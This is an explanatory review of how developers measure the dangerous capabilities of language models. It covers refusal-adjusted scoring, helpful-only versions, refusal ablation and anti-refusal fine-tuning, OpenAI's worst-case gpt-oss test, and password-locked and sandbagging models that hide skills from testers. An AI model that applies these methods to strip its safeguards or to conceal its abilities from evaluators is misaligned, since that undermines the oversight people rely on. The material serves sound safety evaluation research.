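# Finding out which harmful capabilities a language model already has

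## What does it mean for a model to have a harmful capability already?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Because the documents cover many subjects, including chemistry, biology and computer security, a model can pick up skills that its developers never set out to teach. Some of them could help a person do serious harm, and testing for these skills is called dangerous-capability evaluation. The international research agenda *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the main subjects to test: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the ability to act autonomously. Developers use the results to decide whether to keep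 training a model, which safeguards to add and whether to release it.

Researchers were testing what language models know before many of them worried about harm. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave models sentences with a word missing, such as a poet's birthplace, and counted how often the models supplied the right fact. Dangerous skills became a separate subject of study in 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating extreme risks. That year the developers Anthropic and OpenAI also published policies that tied their decisions to measured capabilities. Mary Phuong and colleagues put Shevlane's proposal into practice with tests of hacking, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about itself, and *FUSE* (2026), a later framework for such tests, lists their work among its closest forerunners. WMDP, a public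 benchmark of hazardous knowledge, followed in 2024. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that regulators and funders were backing capability evaluation although nobody had examined what it means to say that a model can do something.

### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models, with some filtering. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. In reinforcement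 learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as the stage in which its models learn to reason at length before they answer. Safety training teaches the model to decline certain requests.

Training stages are less separate in practice than their order suggests. OpenAI reports doing alignment work on Astra from the choice of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, and many developers end pretraining on selected text that already contains worked reasoning.

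"Before training" has to mean before the next planned training step, because an untrained network has no capabilities to test. A developer about to begin instruction tuning tests a base model, and one about to begin another round of reinforcement learning tests a snapshot, a copy saved partway through training. A developer deciding on safeguards or release would naturally test a helpful-only model, which has learned to follow instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in several of these states. Its red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered the scores. Some of the published scores therefore come from that snapshot rather than the released model, though Anthropic considers the snapshot representative.

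### Knowledge, capability, propensity and uplift

Suppose a tenant who knows a little French receives a letter from a landlord in Lyon. A language model may have the knowledge that *loyer* means rent and *bail* means lease. Its capability is whether it can translate the whole letter accurately into English when prompted well. A model could have learned every word in the letter and still garble the clause about notice periods. Propensity is what the model tends to do without instructions. Given only the letter, it might translate it, summarize it, or reply in French. Uplift is how much better the tenant copes with the model than with just a dictionary and a search engine. A professional translator would get almost no uplift from the same model, though the model's capability would be the same.

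The four also differ in dangerous subjects, where the differences matter more. Anthropic says the processes it worries about require both knowledge and skill and can fail at many points, so a model that answers exam questions well may still be a poor guide through the whole task. Its red-teaming rubric scores uplift directly. A 0 means the model provides nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it provides insights that few experts could. Two of the chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Uplift depends on the person and the task as well as the model, so a handful of ratings will vary.

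Capability and propensity also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in educational testing, in which the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak: a model with too little inclination to translate leaves the landlord's letter in French, and one with too much also renders the street address into English. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band. They found that the two measurements together predicted models' behavior better than either did alone.

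When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the bad intention, and the model's propensity matters mostly as a readiness to comply. The model's own tendencies matter much more when it causes harm that nobody asked for. *The Singapore Consensus* therefore treats assessing what a system could do as separate from assessing how likely it is to do it.

### Why a refusal does not show absence

Refusing is a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do. A model that declines to translate a landlord's letter may still be able to translate it, so a test that marks the refusal as a wrong answer measures the model's propensity instead of its capability.

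Refusals and deliberately incomplete answers can greatly distort a model's score. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory know-how, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong and withheld an answer on the other 16, for a score of 63.33%. When OpenAI counted the withheld answers as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra needed only ten of those 16 to match the experts, but the raw score can't show whether it would have got them. The adjusted score is an upper limit for that run, since Astra would probably have missed some of the questions it declined. Refusals also make it harder to compare models. OpenAI attributes some of the large jumps in its reported scores mainly to changes in safety training.

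Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to write good code or solve mathematics problems only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. When the password is missing, the models appear unable to do these tasks, even though they can do them with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore distinguish *exhibiting* a capability from *possessing* it. A model exhibits a capability when it gives good answers across representative inputs, and possesses it when some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers.

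Evaluators can't fully avoid the problem by testing the base model, before anyone has taught it to refuse, because base models sometimes refuse too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests, although it found that the internal signal that accompanies refusal in chat models was already present in the base versions. A few months later, *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions. On average, the base models refused 48% of these and only 3% of harmless requests, while their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful ones. The paper then computed the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful and on harmless instructions, and subtracted that component throughout the network. This nearly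 eliminated refusals in two of the three base models.

The exact refusal rates deserve little weight, because Kissane and colleagues counted stock phrases at the start of an answer, and base models change their behavior with small edits to the prompt. The refusals themselves are harder to dismiss, because other researchers have found them in a model with public training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Olmo-3-7B refused 56.3% of unsafe requests and 5.5% of safe ones with similar wording. They then fixed the first words of the answer and let the model continue. When the answer opened with "Sure," refusals of unsafe requests fell to 17.7%. When it opened with a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay", refusals rose to 81.9% and 0.2% of answers were harmful. When only a space came before "Okay",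 42.4% of answers were harmful.

Base models probably learn to refuse partly from chatbot output, since recent web text contains a good deal of it. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from Olmo's training text in which a paragraph opens with a phrase such as "As an AI". Chatbot output can't be the only source, because LLaMA 1, one of the models that Kissane and colleagues tested, learned from web pages collected before ChatGPT existed and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were blunt, and sometimes it claimed not to understand. It may have learned how human assistants respond to alarming instructions.

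Some developers now deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version. Such training makes base models safer but less useful for measuring capabilities, because evaluators have to look for refusals just as they would with a finished assistant.

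### The best score within a budget

A usable definition has to separate what a model can do from what it happened to do on the day. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows an old pair of words for this, competence and performance. For measurement, competence needs a number. The capability of model M on task T within budget B is the best score over all the elicitation methods that someone could afford within B:

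C(M, T, B) = max S(M, T, e), over all methods e that cost no more than B.

Here S is the score and e is one way of getting the model to perform, such as a prompt, a set of tools, more time to reason or some extra training. The budget B covers money, computing power, expertise and access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, bases the budget on the threat, so that the score reflects what a model can do after as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out.

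The definition has to restrict which methods count, or a model would already have almost any capability. Greenblatt and colleagues would accept a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary, because then the prompt supplies the capability. Extra training raises the same problem, since it can either draw out a skill or teach it, and enough training can teach almost anything.

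By this definition, a measured score is a lower bound on capability, because evaluators try only some of the methods the definition allows and an untried one might score higher. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of a standard set of mathematics problems when prompted in the ordinary way. With two fixed tokens at the start of its answer, the same model, unchanged, solved 78%, slightly more than a version trained with reinforcement learning. If an evaluator had tried only the ordinary prompt, the 42% score would have been accurate but far below the model's capability. The same researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which may mean that none exists or that they missed it.

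A test score can overstate what a model can do. If the test questions were in the training data (contamination), the model may be reciting answers. A lenient grader can also inflate the score. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader in one of its biology tests may pass designs that would not function, while it fails some valid ones. If evaluators try fifty prompts on the same small set of questions and report the best score, that score is partly luck, though a rerun on fresh questions will expose most of that.

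Apart from such errors, finding a capability in a test shows that the model has it. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. OpenAI's system card describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". But in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. That setting may well give the highest score of the available settings, but a better prompt or a little fine-tuning could still raise the score.

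Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds a proof about the tester. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs the tester can, and others too, can hide the extra ability if it knows which pairs the tester can tell apart. It answers as though it made no finer distinctions, and the tester can't detect this from its answers. But a model that confuses two inputs the tester can tell apart must give both the same answer, so a tester who tries both will notice. Testing behavior can therefore establish a minimum but, unless the model cooperates, never a maximum. The theorem is about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient, so it supports the general argument without replacing it.

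A single best score also doesn't show how reliable the skill is. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) separates claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. Which of these matters depends on the harm. One success in fifty may be enough for an attacker who can easily check the results and try again, but of little use if every failure wastes months of work.

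*Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the testers drew the capability out is only a claim about a test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish scores as lower bounds, together with the test conditions. Published scores should also include a date, because the set of affordable methods keeps growing. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that people have drawn unsuspected capabilities out of models long after release.

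There is no agreement on how large the budget should be. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, it need only be large enough to draw out the abilities that human users could, whereas a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered. Google DeepMind concedes that there will always be another way to improve a model's score, and does not say how much effort is enough.

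## How do evaluators draw out what a model can do?

Evaluators usually start with the methods that take the least effort, read through the model's failed attempts, and work harder on tasks where something other than a lack of skill seems to have caused the failure. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an association of large AI developers, recommends separating easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt or a faulty tool, from limits that some attackers could get around and from real gaps in ability. If a bug cuts off half of the instructions, the failure is no evidence about the model, so the testers fix the bug and run the task again. If the model keeps misunderstanding a technical concept however they present it, the failure probably reflects a real gap. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, from an independent evaluation group, warns that testers who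 dismiss real failures as spurious may overestimate the model.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

Evaluators can put worked examples in the prompt to make the task clear. The examples take only a few minutes to write, though they make the prompt longer, and base models almost always need them. Given only a landlord's letter in French, a base model may well continue it with another paragraph of French. If the prompt first shows two other French letters, each followed by an English version, the most likely continuation after the landlord's letter is a translation. A finished assistant usually needs examples less, because it can follow a plain instruction.

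Asking a model to reason step by step helps with problems that are too long to solve in one go. The model can write down intermediate results and build on them, instead of having to start its answer with the first token. This makes the output longer, so each question takes more computing time. Recent reasoning models work this way without being asked. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the same way for every model in a comparison, since a difference in prompts can otherwise look like a difference in ability.

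Evaluators sample a model repeatedly so that an unlucky answer is less likely to make them underestimate it. Answers vary from run to run because the software that runs the model normally picks each token partly at random. Evaluators can ask the same question k times and take the most common answer, or they can count a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, which is called pass@k. Both methods require computing in proportion to k. Pass@k is a fair measure only where an attacker could easily check the results.

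If the attempts were independent, a 5% chance of success would grow to 64% over twenty tries. In practice a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, allow for this with an exponent α:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. When α is 1 the attempts are independent, and smaller values mean that retrying helps less. With α at 0.5, for instance, twenty tries would raise 5% only to about 20%. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, fitted the formula to one model's results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-resourced attacker could afford that while searching published source code for flaws, but so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed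 on a live system.

### Tools, agent software and longer runs

Giving a model tools removes handicaps that come more from its situation than from the model itself. For example, a model that can't run code can only predict what its own program would do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, lists access to a command line, a Python interpreter and the internet. It also lists agent scaffolds (software that leads a model through repeated rounds of action and revision) and setups in which several copies of a model criticize one another's work.

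According to the AI Security Institute, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If so, a model that tested well below a capability threshold could later cross it without further training, because someone built better software around the model. The techniques mostly take skilled labor, and evaluators may have to redo the work for new models and tasks, because the institute finds that current methods often transfer poorly. There is also no standard setup. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers equip their models differently for hacking tests, which makes their results difficult to compare.

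A larger computing budget lets the model reason for longer and take more actions. That helps if the model failed because it ran out of time, but some models manage their time badly however much they have. Wallace and colleagues saw their model waste time on long-running commands, drop promising approaches too soon and guess at answers. Having it propose several next actions at each step and choose the best brought only minor gains. Taking the majority answer did not improve its score on a multiple-choice biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. More sampling is easy to try, but evaluators can't rely on it to reveal much more capability.

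### Versions that do not refuse

Better tools don't help if the model refuses the task. Developers therefore test helpful-only versions, which they make either by training one separately or by training the refusals out of a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "low-refusal models" and advises developers to maintain them purely for assessment. It reasons that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with light fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training), so testing the refusing model would miss abilities those attackers could use.

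Testing a helpful-only model requires extra training and tight security, since a stolen copy would assist anyone. The helpful-only model also differs from the version on sale, and it does not always score higher. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to predict how mutations alter a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and a new helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher result. On a task about viruses entering cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and Astra scored 0.42. Differences this small may well be noise.

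Outside testers need the same access. Before Astra's release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined both ordinary versions of the model and a helpful-only one. For its capability tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally screen the model's traffic.

### Scoring the answers that a model withholds

Evaluators can correct a score for refusals when they have no helpful-only version of the model, or when they want a figure for the model they will release. The two usual corrections rest on different assumptions. On OpenAI's 60-question laboratory test, Astra got 38 right, got 6 wrong and withheld 16 answers, so the result depends on how evaluators treat those 16.

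| Treatment of the 16 withheld answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong (the raw score) | 38 / 60 | 63.3% |
| As good as random guesses among four choices | (38 + 4) / 60 | 70.0% |
| Left out | 38 / 44 | 86.4% |
| All right | (38 + 16) / 60 | 90.0% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes and SecureBio leaves them out, so two sets of "corrected" scores in the same system card mean different things. Leaving a question out amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on it as on the rest, which here means about 14 right out of 16. That assumption may not hold, because the model doesn't refuse at random. It refuses the questions that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than average.

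Counting refusals as successes always gives a score at least as high as leaving them out. This suits decisions about safeguards, where missing a dangerous capability is the worse mistake. It is much less suitable for comparing models, because a model can raise its score by refusing more, and one that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. Both corrections put Astra above the expert baseline of 80%, though random guessing on the questions it refused would have left it at 70%. OpenAI used four biology tests for this capability threshold, and this was the only one where a correction moved Astra from below the expert baseline to above it.

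### How much refusal training hides

Comparing a model with and without its safety training gives a more direct measure. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the research organization FAR.AI that makes this comparison for open-weight models. The software removes the safety training by either fine-tuning or refusal ablation. Fine-tuning trains the model on a small set of examples, such as 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Refusal ablation edits the model's parameters, without further training, to block the internal signal for refusal, much as Kissane and colleagues did with base models.

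An ideal test would put realistic dangerous requests to both versions and check the replies against expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They measured two simpler things and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that covers hazardous subjects with questions that aren't harmful themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with, as judged by an automatic grader. To keep refusals from distorting accuracy, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and counts the most probable letter as its answer. This works even when the model would have refused. The method requires access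 to those probabilities. It also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, so it may underestimate some models' knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran the comparison on chat models from the Llama-3 family. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, and removing the safety training hardly changed it. Removing it did raise compliance, from less than 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. With safety training in place, accuracy multiplied by compliance stayed below 0.05 at almost every size, so a large model looked no more dangerous than a small one. At 95% compliance, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. The gap between models with and without safety training therefore widens with size, and the Qwen-2.5 family showed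 the same pattern.

The trend is more reliable than the individual products. The formula doesn't correct for random guessing, which would score 25% on a four-choice test, so it overstates the smallest models' capability most. It also assumes that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to dangerous ones. Fine-tuning did some damage that the multiple-choice scores didn't show. The quality of answers to harmless trivia usually fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged, but the team couldn't apply it to the largest Llama model on their hardware. Both model families also had fairly ordinary safeguards, so the size of the gap for a model built to resist tampering is still unknown. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that the software suits chat models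 and might need changes to test a base model.

### Training on the dangerous subject

A model that no longer refuses may have the relevant knowledge and still do badly, because the task has an unfamiliar form or because the model has learned habits that suit a chat assistant, such as stopping halfway to ask for confirmation. Fine-tuning on examples from the domain can remove these obstacles. When Hofstätter and colleagues compared ways of recovering hidden capabilities from password-locked models without the password, fine-tuning worked best. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, computing time, and examples that subject experts have to write or check. Evaluators also have to consider whether the training drew out an ability or taught a new one.

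Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only tasks that a grader can score, and it can improve how a model plans and uses tools over a long series of steps. It is usually the most expensive method. Both kinds of training use up test material, because a model's score on questions it has practiced is weak evidence of its ability on new ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI used expensive methods to test gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it was preparing to release. A developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded, and anyone with the skill can retrain it, so testing only the released version would miss much of the risk. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger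 model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous domains, biology and cybersecurity.

The team first made an anti-refusal version of the model, using a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the team gave the model a web browser and trained it on public and internal question sets, along with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, the model worked in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. It could also browse the web for these, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

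The main comparison model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both domains. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help toward creating a known threat. For the biology tests, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 and also compared the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of free-response questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused them all, while the retrained model passed the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three internal tests. It generally outscored the other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's external tests, it scored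 about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

In cybersecurity the same approach achieved very little. The retrained model's gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, neither of which helped here. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the retrained one did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as poor time management, and training on a few hundred extra puzzles did not fix them.

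The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in either domain. OpenAI released both models in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues raise several objections to their own work. Their training sets were small and had no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws, and their agent software was basic. An attacker might also do better by returning to pretraining and restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They partly answer this last objection with a comparison to OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. After similar anti-refusal training, o4-mini scored about the same on the biology tests, which suggests that restoring the data would bring no quick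 gain.

The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because the team did not retrain them. It understates what an attacker could do with those models, and so makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward than it was. This does little to weaken the claim that the release added little risk. The claim that the model was below High is less secure because it depends on o3. If OpenAI misjudged o3, the same mistake would affect its judgment of gpt-oss. Judging each release by what it adds is also a problem, because a series of open-weight models, each only slightly ahead of the last, could pass a dangerous level without any one of them looking important. Wallace and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider absolute risk.

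### Matching the effort to the attacker

The Frontier Model Forum asks evaluators to work out what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, from people who rely on common jailbreaks to those able to strip out safety training. A seven-figure training run makes sense for testing a model that a well-funded group could download, but makes little sense for finding out what a novice could get from a chat window. The AI Security Institute adds that attackers differ in subject knowledge as well as technical skill and computing power, and that someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one will write worse prompts and get less out of the same model.

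Attackers' methods often improve quickly after a model's release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for later techniques or treating test results as valid only for a limited time. It also says that in cybersecurity, developers often test a model before adding any safeguards, to find its maximum ability, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards reduce it. They test once more as close to release as possible, because the last stages of training can add capabilities.

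The AI Security Institute has written a checklist based on its own practice. Following it, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material from leaking into development, and look for obvious failures they can fix. They report both the methods that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones.

Published results have tended to give less detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, but all of them were weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail. A reader of a low score in such a report may be unable to tell whether the developer tried a seven-figure training run or a single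 prompt.

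## When does further training reveal a capability, and when does it teach one?

Suppose a model fails a test of laboratory troubleshooting, then passes after its developers fine-tune it on some examples. The training may have drawn out a latent skill, meaning one the model already had, or it may have taught the model a new one. The final score doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does the starting score, because a latent skill can look just like an absent one until someone trains the model (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*).

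If a skill is latent, anyone able to fine-tune the model may need only a handful of examples to use it, so safety depends mostly on who has access to the model. An attacker who has to teach the model the skill also needs teaching material, so restricting access to hazardous documents and expert demonstrations helps somewhat.

### Models with a deliberately hidden skill

To find out whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024, called password-locked models. They had about 7 billion parameters and imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt began and ended with the password, an ordinary sentence asking for careful reading. A perfect elicitation method should raise the models' score without the password to their score with it.

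The team tried to recover four skills without the password: programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. For tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorize.

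Unlocking one skill often unlocked others. Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored ability in the others, and when a model was locked in both programming and mathematics, training on demonstrations of one restored both. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Transfer between the multiple-choice subjects was less consistent.

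Recovery failed or fell short in three situations:

- On code mistakes, training on reference explanations left the model well below its score with the password. Explanations written by the strong model itself closed the gap, so the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference answers well.
- Demonstrations from a mediocre model raised the score above that model's own level, but often left it far below the password score, however many the team used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
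- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill with no demonstrations at all. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

One objection is that a lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. When the team tested tiny models that had learned the lock from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations. The team also warned that its models had been trained specifically on the hidden skills, which may have made those skills easier to bring out than ones a model picks up by accident.

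Later tests have supported the main result but made it harder to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build models and another work out which had hidden skills. Fine-tuning on one transcript of a correct solution recovered the full performance of every locked model. But it also raised an unlocked model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, so a quick gain doesn't prove that anyone had hidden a skill. It may only mean that the ordinary test had understated what the model could do.

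One of the locked models, Oak, was locked only on hacking puzzles. The password raised its score by 13 points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. The training evidently did more than undo the lock, although the team reported the highest score from each training run, which may have inflated the gain. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. A second model with a much broader lock did improve across tasks, so transfer may depend on how narrowly a skill is hidden.

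Demonstrations also seem more dependable than reinforcement learning for revealing a capability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could keep a skill hidden when it was applied, but training on demonstrations soon brought the skill back.

Two newer methods recover locked skills without training on any examples, so they can't have taught the answers. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restored the full capability of three locked models by setting one direction in a single layer's internal state to the value it has when the model answers honestly. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off certain attention heads,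 the components that pass information between tokens. They chose the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most when the model underperformed. This recovered suppressed scores in four open-weight models, by varying amounts, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. Both methods compare honest with dishonest behavior, and an evaluator may not have reliable honest examples from an unfamiliar model.

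### Measuring how fast a model relearns

Outside these experiments there is no password, so evaluators have to judge from the training itself whether a skill was latent. A model that already has most of a skill should improve faster than one that lacks it. The recovered share expresses this as a number:

recovered share after n training tokens = (S(n) − S(0)) / (S_ref − S(0)).

S(0) is the score before the extra training, and S(n) is the score after n tokens of it. S_ref is a reference score, such as that of a version of the model known to have the skill. With the password score as the reference, Oak's share is 35/13, or about 2.7. A share above 1 means that the reference was too low or that the training did more than restore the skill.

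Evaluators have to compare a model's recovered share with that of a control, a model that never saw the relevant material. Suppose a model scores 30% on a biology test, the reference score is 80%, and a million tokens of extra training raise the model to 60%. Its recovered share is 0.6, because it gained 30 of the 50 points between its starting score and the reference. If a control with the same starting score only reaches 35% after the same training, its share is 0.1, and most of the first model's gain probably came from knowledge it already had. If the control also reaches 60%, the training text may have taught the subject quickly, or both models may have learned the format of the test.

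A good control has the same size and training history as the model under test, apart from the missing material. Pretraining a second frontier model as a control would be extremely expensive, so most clean comparisons come from smaller models, including those used in experiments on filtering and unlearning.

Researchers can also limit how many parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't store much new knowledge, so the gain from training so few must depend almost entirely on what the model had already learned.

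Donoway and colleagues measure the information that a model absorbs from its training examples. They start from the model's loss on an example, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer given the model's predictions. A blind guess among four choices costs 2 bits, and a confident correct prediction costs almost none. Their measure, excess description length, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

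where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Two models can train on the same 1,000 four-choice questions, both starting at a loss of 2 bits per question and finishing at 0.5, and have very different EDLs. If the first drops to 0.5 after a single example, its EDL is 1.5 bits, while if the second improves steadily over all 1,000, its EDL is about 750 bits. The first needed only a hint about what to do, but the second had to learn the material. If the answers are random, EDL is about zero however long the training lasts, because nothing the model memorizes helps with new questions.

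*Bits That Count* used this measure in a set of experiments and found that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. The pattern held across several model families and kinds of task, and controlled tests linked it to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The measure still depends on the training method. Learning a new answer format can also look like gaining a skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

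### Does reinforcement learning create skills?

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model learns from its own attempts instead of from worked answers. Researchers disagree about whether this can create a skill or only makes an existing one reliable, and much of their evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The usual way to estimate it is to draw N samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k samples would include at least one of them:

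pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

If a model gets 2 answers right in 100 samples, its estimated chance of success on one try is 2%. Its chance of at least one success in fifty tries, called pass@50, is estimated as the chance that 50 of those samples, picked at random, include a right answer. The probability of missing both right answers is (50/100) × (49/99), or about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%. Training that raised the model's success on a single try from 2% to 75% would look like a large gain, though the untrained model could already do as well with fifty tries.

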